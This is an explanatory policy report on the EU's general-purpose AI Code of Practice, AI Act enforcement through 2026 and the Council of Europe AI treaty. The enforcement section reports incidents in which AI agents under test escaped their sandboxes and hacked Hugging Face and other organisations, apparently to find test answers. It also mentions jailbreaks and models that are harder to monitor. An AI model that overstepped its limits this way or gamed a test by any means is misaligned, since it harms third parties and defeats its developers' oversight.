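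The Commission also denied any inequality. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told Kroet that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". The Commission's own web page contradicts that, because it lists the provider workshops as additional to the plenary.

The chairs published no further draft between 11 March and 10 July. In late June, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, by Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati in Tech Policy Press, reported that leading American companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Oueslati worked for The Future Society, which had its own aims for the Code. If the report is accurate, the companies could still argue over the wording while other participants had not seen it.

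### The complaint about the contractors

The AI Office also hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Brussels think tank CEPS to help run the process. Insiders told the two watchdogs that these contractors handled communication with participants, prepared meetings and collected questions. They also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Because hundreds of organisations commented, whoever writes the summaries can affect which points the drafters notice.

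All three had ties to companies that the Code would cover. Wavestone helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, when it was already working on the Code. Accenture, which bought Intellera in April 2024, describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others. CEPS counted Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members. Members pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year for access to its task forces and a say in its research priorities. At those rates, these five would together pay €75,000 to €150,000 a year.

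EU rules require the Commission to reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could affect its impartiality. But such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, as Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the watchdogs. He thought them lawful but possibly problematic from a democratic point of view. The important question was whether the contractors had declared their ties and the Commission had checked them. The Commission did not answer the watchdogs' questions before they published.

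The two groups then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported on 3 June that they did so because the Commission had failed to respond. According to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, the complaint accused Wavestone and Intellera of having a direct commercial interest in the rules. The article names CEPS as the third contractor but does not report the same accusation against it. The Ombudsman had already warned in 2020 about giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the market they advise on.

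The outcome of the complaint is unclear. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three AI inquiries that were open in spring 2026, none of which concerns the contractors. The Ombudsman may have closed the case by then or never opened an inquiry. Neither would show whether the contractors had a conflict of interest.

### Staying in or walking out

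Reporters Without Borders, the press-freedom organisation, wanted the Code to protect people's right to reliable information. It was concerned about deepfakes, propaganda and the inaccurate information that language models routinely produce. The drafts did not require every provider to assess risks to this right, and the organisation withdrew from the drafting process.

Other groups had similar complaints and stayed. One representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that if groups kept taking part, the Commission could present the result as approved by civil society, but if they left, the minimum requirements might fall further. An organisation whose main demand had already failed had little to lose by leaving, while safety-focused institutes had more reason to stay because the tests, thresholds and outside evaluations they cared about were still in the text.

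The drafters were in a weak bargaining position because the Code was voluntary and would have been of little use if no major developer signed it. They therefore needed the companies' consent more than anyone else's. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. A civil society participant thought the drafters were trying to concede just enough to get the companies to sign.

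### Three disputes, from draft to final text

#### Discrimination and other fundamental-rights risks

The participants argued at length over which risks every provider of a systemic-risk model should have to assess. The first draft included large-scale discrimination. The second kept it but introduced a weaker, optional category, "additional risks for consideration", for other risks to fundamental rights, democracy and the environment. In their papers, Google and Microsoft then used identical wording to ask for large-scale, illegal discrimination to be moved to the optional category. The third draft moved it, so a provider would have to examine such a risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission to express "great concern".

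The matching text is strong evidence that the two companies coordinated, but weaker evidence that they caused the change, because the drafters could also have had a legal reason for it. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, and a simple program for sorting job applications can discriminate as badly as a frontier model, so discrimination arguably falls outside that definition. But the definition also expressly includes harm to fundamental rights, and a model that thousands of employers use can spread one bias much further than a simple program can.

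The final Code lists four risks that every signatory to the safety chapter must assess, and discrimination is not among them. But it goes somewhat further than the third draft, because signatories must also look for other systemic risks. An appendix lists the areas they are to consider: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression. The provider then decides whether any of these is a systemic risk of its model. Van der Geest had asked of the third draft who would judge what was foreseeable, and under the final Code the provider still makes that judgment in the first instance.

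#### Evaluation by outsiders

Safety-focused institutes wanted independent experts to test the most capable models before release. The first draft mentioned such experts but largely let providers decide when to involve them. By the third draft, providers had to obtain an outside assessment before release, with exceptions.

The final text keeps a version of this duty. Independent evaluators must test the model for systemic risks in addition to the provider's own tests, with two exceptions. A provider can skip the outside evaluation if it shows that the model is at least as safe as an earlier one whose risks were acceptable. It can also skip it if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

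The second exception matters most while qualified evaluators are scarce. A provider that publishes demanding terms and receives no suitable offers could release its model without outside testing. Once a model is released, the Code also requires its provider to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, including to versions with the fewest safeguards. Models that qualify as similarly safe are exempt from this requirement too.

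Companies resisted these measures, but a participant from an AI governance non-profit said the pushback was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

#### Copyright checks on other people's datasets

AI developers collect some training data by crawling the web and obtain the rest from others as ready-made datasets. The early drafts of the code would have required them to carry out "copyright due diligence" on those datasets. Google and Microsoft objected that the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof by forcing them to prove their compliance. BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, told the Swedish government that copyright was the "make or break" chapter.

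The third draft replaced due diligence on third-party datasets with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about them. It also replaced a ban on using the model in ways that infringe copyright with reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. The final Code has no separate measure on third-party datasets.

The code regulates how developers crawl the web. Signatories must not get around paywalls, must obey machine-readable instructions that tell crawlers to stay away, and must exclude sites that courts or authorities have identified as persistent large-scale infringers. They must also try to prevent the model from reproducing protected works and give rightsholders a way to complain. A developer that downloads a finished collection of pirated books is not crawling, so these measures would not cover it, although copyright law still applies. Open Future, a digital-rights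 think tank, had pointed out this gap in the third draft. Meta had already used such a collection, LibGen, a database of 7.5 million pirated books, to train Llama 3.

Writers also wanted to know which works a company had used for training. Nina George of the European Writers' Council argued that without a list of titles, authors could neither complain nor check whether companies respected their refusals. The Commission dealt with this outside the Code, in a template for the public summary of training content. Companies use it to list the main datasets and the most heavily used websites, but they do not have to list individual works.

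### How the safety and security chapter works

The chapter describes a cycle that a provider goes through for each model with systemic risk. One such provider might be a company about to release a model with strong capabilities in biology.

The company must first write a safety and security framework, which explains how it will assess and manage systemic risks for all its models. The framework states when the company will run tests during development, what level of risk it will accept, which safeguards it will use and who is responsible for each decision. The company must also estimate when it will build models that reach higher levels of risk than its present ones. It must send the framework to the AI Office within five business days of completing it, and review it at least once a year.

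Next, the company identifies the risks. Four are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, modify or shut down the model;
- help with large-scale or sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving large populations or important decision-makers.

The company adds any other risks it finds in its own search. It writes scenarios for each risk, such as one in which a person with little training might use the model to grow a dangerous virus.

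The company then analyses how likely and how severe each scenario is, using published research, past incidents and evaluations of the model. The evaluations must show what the model is capable of. If a determined attacker could improve the model's answers with extra software or further training, the testers should try that too, because testing with simple questions alone would underestimate the danger. The company combines the results into an estimate of the risk, which may be a number, a range or a category such as "high".

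The company must then set acceptance criteria, on which the rest of the chapter depends. For each compulsory risk, it defines measurable tiers, based mainly on the model's capabilities. It might put a model that repeats textbook biology in a low tier and one that can guide a beginner through growing a virus in a high one. At least one tier must be above anything the model has reached, so that the company decides in advance what to do if a model gets there. The company must also leave a safety margin, since tests can miss capabilities and safeguards can fail. If the risk is not acceptable, it must add safeguards and reassess the model, restrict it, delay its release or withdraw it.

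The Code leaves each provider to set the tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable, and the provider must justify its choices to the AI Office. Two companies could therefore test equally capable models, get the same results, reach different decisions and both comply with the Code.

As safeguards, the company could remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its answers, or give the full version only to approved laboratories. These safeguards have to withstand attempts to get around them, such as "jailbreaks", which are prompts written to make a model ignore its restrictions.

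Security is a separate requirement because a thief who copies the model's parameters can remove most of these safeguards. The company must state which attackers it intends to guard against, including at least outside criminals and its own staff, and must protect the parameters with measures such as encryption and strict access limits. This duty does not apply if anyone can already download a more capable model.

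The company records all this in a model report, which includes why it considers the release acceptable and the results of outside evaluations. It must send the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it has a good reason and sends an interim version. The company updates the report when the risks change materially, and at least every six months for its most capable models. It must also tell staff how to report concerns and must not retaliate against those who do.

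After release, the company watches for serious incidents. The Code replaces the Act's "without undue delay" with deadlines, which run from the day the provider learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
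| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

If the company discovered on 1 March that hackers had stolen the model, its first report would be due by 6 March. It would send updates at least every four weeks until it had resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of doing so. The fundamental-rights entry is broader than the list of compulsory risks, so a company might have to report a discrimination incident of a kind it had never been required to test for.

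### Who signed

By 1 August 2025, about two dozen companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others were small firms that do not develop frontier models, so the safety chapter had little practical effect on them. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's list of signatories.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. It must therefore show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

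Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta had made much the same complaint in a confidential paper, which called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Later changes weakened several provisions that companies objected to, but did not persuade Meta to sign. They may have helped persuade Google, which signed after expressing doubts, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have refused a stricter text. Meta has the same duties under the Act as the signatories, and has to prove its compliance without the Code (the next section covers enforcement).

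### Does the Code do what the Act asks?

The AI Act requires providers to document how much energy their models use, but the Code lets them omit the figure when they lack the necessary information, for instance because the company that owns the data centre has not supplied it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, complained to the Ombudsman in October 2025 that this exemption violates the Act and makes the requirement unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*).

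The Commission told Lagodinsky that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate and could not amend it. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, questioned this position and asked the Commission to explain it (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). She opened the inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*) and also asked how the Commission would decide whether to approve the Code formally, which would give it general validity across the EU. When she closed the case in October, she encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy consumption data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

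The dispute is about a single figure, but the Commission's argument would apply to any part of the Code. The 13 experts finished their work in July 2025, so if the Commission can't correct individual provisions, a group that finds a conflict with the Act has no obvious way to get it fixed except through a new code or a court case.

Rights groups have the strongest grounds for disappointment. In an open letter about the third draft, civil society organisations objected that measures against fundamental-rights abuses, child sexual abuse material and privacy violations were voluntary, and that companies building products on a model were left to assess such harms. The final Code includes these subjects in the provider's search for risks. But a provider can examine them briefly, conclude that the risks are not systemic and never run a test, which it can't do for biological weapons or loss of control.

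Safety-focused institutes got much more from the Code. The risks that providers must assess include the ones these institutes worry about most, and providers must write down risk thresholds before they reach them, bring in outside testers in many cases and report the theft of a model within days. None of that is in the text of the Act. But CFG had asked in 2024 for compulsory outside evaluation both before companies release a model and before they develop the next generation. The Code allows exceptions to the first and has no equivalent of the second.

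The two camps did agree about the companies' influence. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, from the safety camp, said the Commission's attempt to be friendly to business was disproportionately benefiting the largest technology companies. The final safety chapter lets those companies make the most important decision, whether a model is safe enough to release. The AI Office can learn about a new model before its release, through the notification the Act requires and the company's framework, but it may not see the full case for releasing the model until customers are already using it.

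## How is the EU enforcing its frontier AI rules, and who outside government takes part?

So far the EU has enforced its frontier AI rules only by requesting information from companies. Since its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, the AI Office has sent requests to more than 30 companies. It then sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had hacked other organisations during tests. By early December the Commission had not announced any fines, although it was reportedly preparing formal proceedings against both companies. Independent experts can alert the AI Office to dangerous models, and civil society organisations sit on an advisory body. But civil society organisations have no formal way to complain that a developer has broken the rules for its models.

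### From a question to a fine

The usual first step is a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. The AI Office can ask for the documents the Act requires providers to keep, and for anything else it needs to check compliance. According to Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn that the Commission can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

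If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets it demand the model's parameters, its source code and access to the servers that run it. Its testers can also change the model's internal state while they use it. The Commission can make the company switch off any logging of what the testers do, because a company that could watch the tests might adjust its model to pass them.

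The Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. When it judges their independence, it has to consider whether they had a contract with the company being evaluated or another provider during at least the previous 12 months. This could exclude some of the most experienced testers, who often work for the developers.

The Commission can then order a company to correct a breach or reduce a risk. In serious cases it can restrict the model or take it off the EU market. A company may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. If the Commission provisionally finds a breach and there is a risk of serious harm, it can keep the model off the market temporarily without waiting for formal proceedings.

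Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It has five years to act, counted from the breach or, if the breach continued, from the day it ended. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the calculation is:

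3% × €20 billion = €600 million

The maximum fine is €15 million for a company with a turnover of up to €500 million. Above that, it is 3% of turnover. The actual fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach.

Losing access to the EU market could cost a company more than a fine. If the €20 billion company earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, a two-month ban would cost it about €670 million in sales. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, as he says they did under earlier EU laws on data protection and cybersecurity (*How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, Help Net Security, 2026).

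### The Hugging Face intrusion

The first test of these powers arose from an incident in July 2026, before they took effect. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from outside systems. Two of the models generated more than 700 agents, which worked together to break into Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and datasets, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

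The agents got out onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's internal software (KultureGeek, *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*). They then compromised Hugging Face's systems while looking for the answers to the test OpenAI had set them. They were apparently still trying to do well on the test, but by a method nobody had authorised.

OpenAI called the intrusion an unprecedented security incident. It involved two of the Code of Practice's compulsory risks, loss of control and cyberattacks.

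Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its Claude models had hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Irregular, a company that ran tests for Anthropic, had misconfigured the environment and left it connected to the internet. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the models did not have to find a way through a barrier first. The models used simple techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

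In September Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) recounts that the model had found information online and guessed login details that it treated as part of the exercise. Three of the leading developers, all signatories of the Code of Practice, had therefore lost control of a test within a few months.

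Officials said OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The EU's public response was slower. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had stayed silent about the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

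The AI Act exempts research, and the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents both happened during tests. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, argue that the current rules do not cover research, testing or development and so leave Europeans unprotected (The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*).

The Commission rejects this. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that it would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. On this reading, the AI Office could act after a model escaped but could not require a company to contain its tests better beforehand.

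A broader argument relies on Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from the development of their models, as well as from their sale or use. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the Commission's plans, who said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the EU's courts accepted this, containing a model during testing would be part of a provider's duties from the start. The argument is strongest for a model already on the EU market, because its provider clearly has duties under Article 55, and much weaker for an experimental model that the company never releases.

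The intrusion came before the Commission's power to fine began, so OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot punish it for the intrusion. That defence would not cover later failures, such as OpenAI leaving the same weakness in its tests or giving the AI Office misleading answers.

Finally, the Commission needs a link to the EU market, and officials have asked both companies whether the breaches affected EU-based organisations.

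### What the AI Office has asked so far

The Commission sent its first requests for information in late August 2026, but reports disagree about the day. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August, and Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date cannot be right, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. That date may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, published that weekend. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies, but it did not name them or call the requests an investigation (The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026)).

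Under the requests, companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office had to supply a summary and explain how they followed EU copyright law. Developers of the most advanced models also had to answer safety questions about how they secured their models, how they used outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. The questions on security included whether developers ran their models in environments the models could not break out of.

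The Office had tried a less formal approach with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office found these insufficient, according to Euronews reporting summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

The AI Office sent the companies more specific questions in the autumn. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the questions went out on Friday 6 November, although Bloomberg dates the Commission's approach to October. The Office asked how many incidents had happened, which had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. Uuk notes that it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

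Virkkunen explained the second round by saying that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. If so, a duty to report incidents will miss some of the most important ones, even when the company is honest.

KultureGeek reports that both companies' replies arrived on 24 November. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against the companies that month, or in January if the decision was delayed. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law, and the Commission can close a case without a fine.

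### Penalties early, or cooperation first?

Shortly before enforcement began, SaferAI and other organisations and researchers wrote to Virkkunen and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, urging them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). They argued that the law would lose credibility if the Commission never imposed a fine where one was justified, though they did not ask for one in every case.

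Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years, so she wanted the message on record before the first decisions. She also thought the AI Office should concentrate its few staff on the handful of companies with the most capable models. It could start with cyber risks, but it should not neglect biological weapons or loss of control just because no visible accident had happened yet.

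The Commission preferred to begin with cooperation. It had promised to work closely with providers during the first year of the duties, especially those that signed the Code. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, describes its approach then as "very cooperative". As the new powers took effect, an official said the AI Office still intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue".

There are good reasons for this. The companies know far more about their models than the regulator does. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed officials about their incidents before announcing them publicly, and companies may volunteer less if every disclosure leads to a penalty. A fine that depends on a disputed reading of the research exemption could also fail in court and weaken the Commission's authority.

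When the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. Proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could provoke a similar reaction. This political risk may also explain a delay, but it has no bearing on whether the companies complied.

The evidence from 2026 supports early use of the power to demand information more clearly than early fines. The AI Office did not learn enough from voluntary documents, and even mandatory incident reports left gaps. A company that has done the required work can answer a formal request with little effort, and the Commission would have a better basis for any penalty once it had the answers.

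In November an open letter to national leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain called on the EU to be ready to go beyond requests and use every enforcement step, up to fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell also signed it. The letter also called for the capacity to check what companies report, such as how much computing power they used and how their models performed in tests. Otherwise, the signatories argued, the strictest duties would depend on the companies' own declarations.

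### A small office with a large job

A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 people on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Virkkunen told the Parliament that 40 of 140 staff worked on safety (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*), while The New Indian Express put the total at about 125. If the 38 safety staff divided up the companies that received the August requests, each would have about one company to examine and little time left to test models.

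The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget, although AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) presented the expansion as already under way. Benifei said that the Office also needs political backing, operational independence and technical staff who can deliver decisions quickly.

Government access to advanced AI models does not depend only on legal power. In spring 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected partners. The UK's AI Security Institute was the only government body that had tested the model directly, while the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access (The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*). The UK is outside the EU, so its institute had no powers under the AI Act. OpenAI,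 by contrast, offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model on its own initiative.

Virkkunen said that access would become mandatory where necessary once the new powers took effect in August. That prevents companies from refusing access, but US export controls had also held up Mythos, which the EU waited months to test. An EU official admitted that this could happen again. A Commission order cannot secure access if American law forbids the company to comply. The Office also needs people who can run demanding tests, and has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as lead scientific adviser to help with this work.

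### The Scientific Panel

Independent experts have the strongest formal role of any outside group. In June 2026 the Commission appointed 60 of them to a Scientific Panel, which advises the AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose AI models. They serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms, and no more than three can come from any one country. Most are academics, and others come from independent research, civil society or bodies linked to the public sector, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

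The Panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model that may pose a systemic risk. A simple majority of members must approve the alert, which has to identify the provider and set out the facts and reasons. The Commission can then request information, evaluate the model or demand changes, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains.

An alert does not oblige the Commission to do any of this, but it would be hard to ignore because it would come from experts the Commission chose. If a third of its members, or 20 people, agree, the Panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a company.

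The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland. Several members helped shape the rules from outside government. The vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, worked on proposals for the AI Act at The Future Society. Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung helped write the Code of Practice, and Lorenzo Pacchiardi co-wrote a proposal for classifying models. These appointments give people from research and think tanks a direct part in enforcement, but they serve as individuals, and a duty of confidentiality prevents them from passing what they learn to the organisations they come from.

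The Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control. It also discussed whether people can still monitor the newest models, and the prospect of AI systems improving themselves. Besides advising, its members can carry out evaluations if the Commission appoints them, which it can do without an open selection.

### The Advisory Forum

The Advisory Forum is larger and has less power. Its 174 members come from companies, universities and civil society (Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules*). The part of the Act that provides for the Forum applied from August 2025, but the Commission did not appoint the members until June 2026, so the Forum could not advise during the first ten months of the duties on model providers.

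At its second meeting, on 16 November, the Forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights organisation, as co-chair for non-commercial members. Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese AI company, became co-chair for commercial members. Both will serve for two years. The AI Office briefed the Forum on its enforcement work, and members discussed whether to advise on AI companions or AI agents.

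This arrangement gives civil society a more equal position than it had in drafting the Code. But the Forum cannot issue alerts like the Panel's. It also has 174 members, some with opposing interests, and may struggle to agree on advice about a particular company.

### Who can report a breach?

The AI Office has opened three channels for reports. The one for the general public, a complaint tool, excludes complaints about model providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55, which include the duties on frontier models, according to Help Net Security. Individuals and organisations can use the tool to report AI systems that the Office supervises, such as a chatbot from the company that made the underlying model. They must give their names and contact details.

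Employees, contractors and others who work with a provider can report breaches of those duties through a whistleblower tool. They can stay anonymous while answering the Office's questions through a secure inbox. This may be the most valuable channel for frontier AI, because insiders may know about a failed test or a hidden incident long before anyone else.

The third channel is for companies that build products on someone else's model. They can complain that the model's provider has broken the rules, and if the Commission opens proceedings as a result, it must hear their views before it closes the case. A digital-rights group with the same evidence has no such right, but it can publish what it knows or write to the AI Office, which then decides whether to act.

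## What did civil society win and lose in the Council of Europe's AI treaty?

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention contains several provisions civil society organisations asked for, including remedies for people whose rights an AI system violates and independent oversight in each country. But they lost the two disputes they fought hardest. They wanted the treaty to cover companies as fully as governments, but it lets each state choose its own measures for companies, including voluntary ones. They also opposed exemptions for national security and defence, and the treaty has both. From January 2023, the negotiating states drafted the text in meetings closed to observers. The treaty is not yet in force, and few of its provisions relate to the risks of frontier AI.

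### How the observers lost their place in the drafting

The work began in 2019 with a preparatory committee, whose observers helped write its documents. Homo Digitalis (2020), a Greek digital-rights group, reported helping to draft three chapters of a committee report, including one on the main features of a legal framework. The committee adopted its recommendations for a treaty at its last meeting, which ended on 2 December 2021, according to *The Council of Europe's recommendation for a legal framework on AI*.

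A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence took over in April 2022 and elected Thomas Schneider of Switzerland as its chair, as Digital Watch's *Council of Europe's Committee on AI holds inaugural meeting* (2022) reported. That September he presented a first text for discussion, the "zero draft", which used most of the preparatory committee's ideas. It included a right to have a human review decisions that an AI system had made or substantially influenced. It also defined some practices that states might prohibit, such as certain kinds of social scoring and emotion recognition.

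At the same meeting the committee moved the drafting to a smaller group. Only potential parties (the EU and the states that might join the treaty) could belong to it, according to the minutes in the Council of Europe's *2nd Plenary Meeting* (2023). The United States, Canada and Japan could therefore help write the treaty although they are not members of the Council of Europe. The civil society groups that had helped prepare it could not, and neither could business observers.

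Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* quotes a Euractiv report that the United States had asked for closed drafting so that countries' positions would not become public. Euractiv's anonymous sources said the committee had never formally agreed to this. They said the secretariat recorded the proposal in the minutes as if it had been agreed, because it was under American pressure and wanted the United States to sign the treaty.

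Whatever happened in September, the committee confirmed the arrangement in January 2023. Six organisations asked to join the drafting group or at least observe it. They included AlgorithmWatch and the Conference of International NGOs, which has a special status at the Council of Europe. Four member states supported closer observation. The Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023) records Schneider's reply that civil society had already shaped the preparatory work and that not every step of a treaty negotiation is open to everyone. Observers could still comment and propose wording in the full committee, which would meet before and after each drafting session. They would also receive the new text within days, with reasons for the changes.

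This gave observers more than most participants in the EU's Code of Practice later got, since those participants never saw minutes of the meetings that excluded them. There is also a case for private talks, because a government can give way more easily if nobody has published its opening demand. But observers who see only the finished compromise can't tell which state asked for it, so they don't know which national government to lobby.

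In *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) argued that the committee had followed the wrong precedent. The Council of Europe had drafted its 2001 Cybercrime Convention, which was mainly about police cooperation, in a similar way. But when it later updated its data protection convention, civil society took part.

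### The EU asks for more time

The EU caused a separate problem for the groups in September 2022, when it told that month's meeting that neither the Commission nor any EU country could take an official position on the zero draft until the EU had a negotiating mandate. This left 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 members unable to take official positions on the substance of the text. The Council of the EU later gave the legal reason, which was that the EU was entitled to negotiate the treaty as a bloc because it was likely to affect common EU rules. The EU was still negotiating the most relevant of those rules, the AI Act.

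In *Civil society responds to the Council of Europe Treaty on AI*, a statement published by AlgorithmWatch, eight organisations objected to the EU's suggestions that the committee start with less important parts of the treaty, such as the preamble, and that it align the treaty with the AI Act. They argued that the Act regulates a market, whereas the treaty was meant to protect rights, including those of people in the 19 Council of Europe member states outside the EU. They also warned that long talks on the Act could delay the treaty.

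Global Partners Digital (2022), one of the eight, explained that the committee's next meeting had moved from November 2022 to January 2023. The Commission received its mandate on 21 November. The direct delay was about two months. The negotiations then missed their autumn 2023 deadline and ended in March 2024, three months after the political deal on the AI Act, but it is unclear how much of that second delay the EU caused.

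By June 2023 the EU had become the groups' most important ally in pushing for the treaty to cover companies. The United States wanted it to cover only the public sector unless a state chose to extend it to companies, and the EU opposed this, as Euractiv reported in *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international treaty* (2023). Some governments also wanted to turn rights such as data protection into general "principles", which would leave governments more room for interpretation.

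Eleven organisations protested in a letter of 4 July 2023, *Negotiations of Council of Europe [Framework] Convention on AI, Rule of Law* (2023), that the states had shut civil society out of both the formal and the informal drafting meetings. They called this contrary to the committee's own terms of reference, under which it was supposed to strengthen civil society's "meaningful participation". The signatories included rights groups, the European consumer organisation BEUC and Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank that works on AI safety. The letter did not reopen the drafting group, but its eight demands can be compared with the final text.

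### Are private companies covered?

States that wanted a narrow treaty had given their reasons at the September 2022 meeting. Some delegations said that the treaty should not burden innovation or duplicate human rights law, and that it should perhaps concentrate on public authorities. Delegations from outside Europe in particular wanted a text that could work globally and did not reflect only a European point of view.

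In early 2024, negotiators were still deciding whether the treaty would cover private companies. ECNL, which represented the Conference of International NGOs in the talks, reported that they were considering several ways for states to leave companies out. It counted 130 signatories to a joint letter and said there were parallel letters to the American government and the EU delegation. The joint letter, *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024), dated 5 March, six days before the final round began, argued that private companies supply most AI systems and often use them too, so a treaty without them would give those companies "a blank check". The signatories included EDRi, Reporters Without Borders and the European Broadcasting Union.

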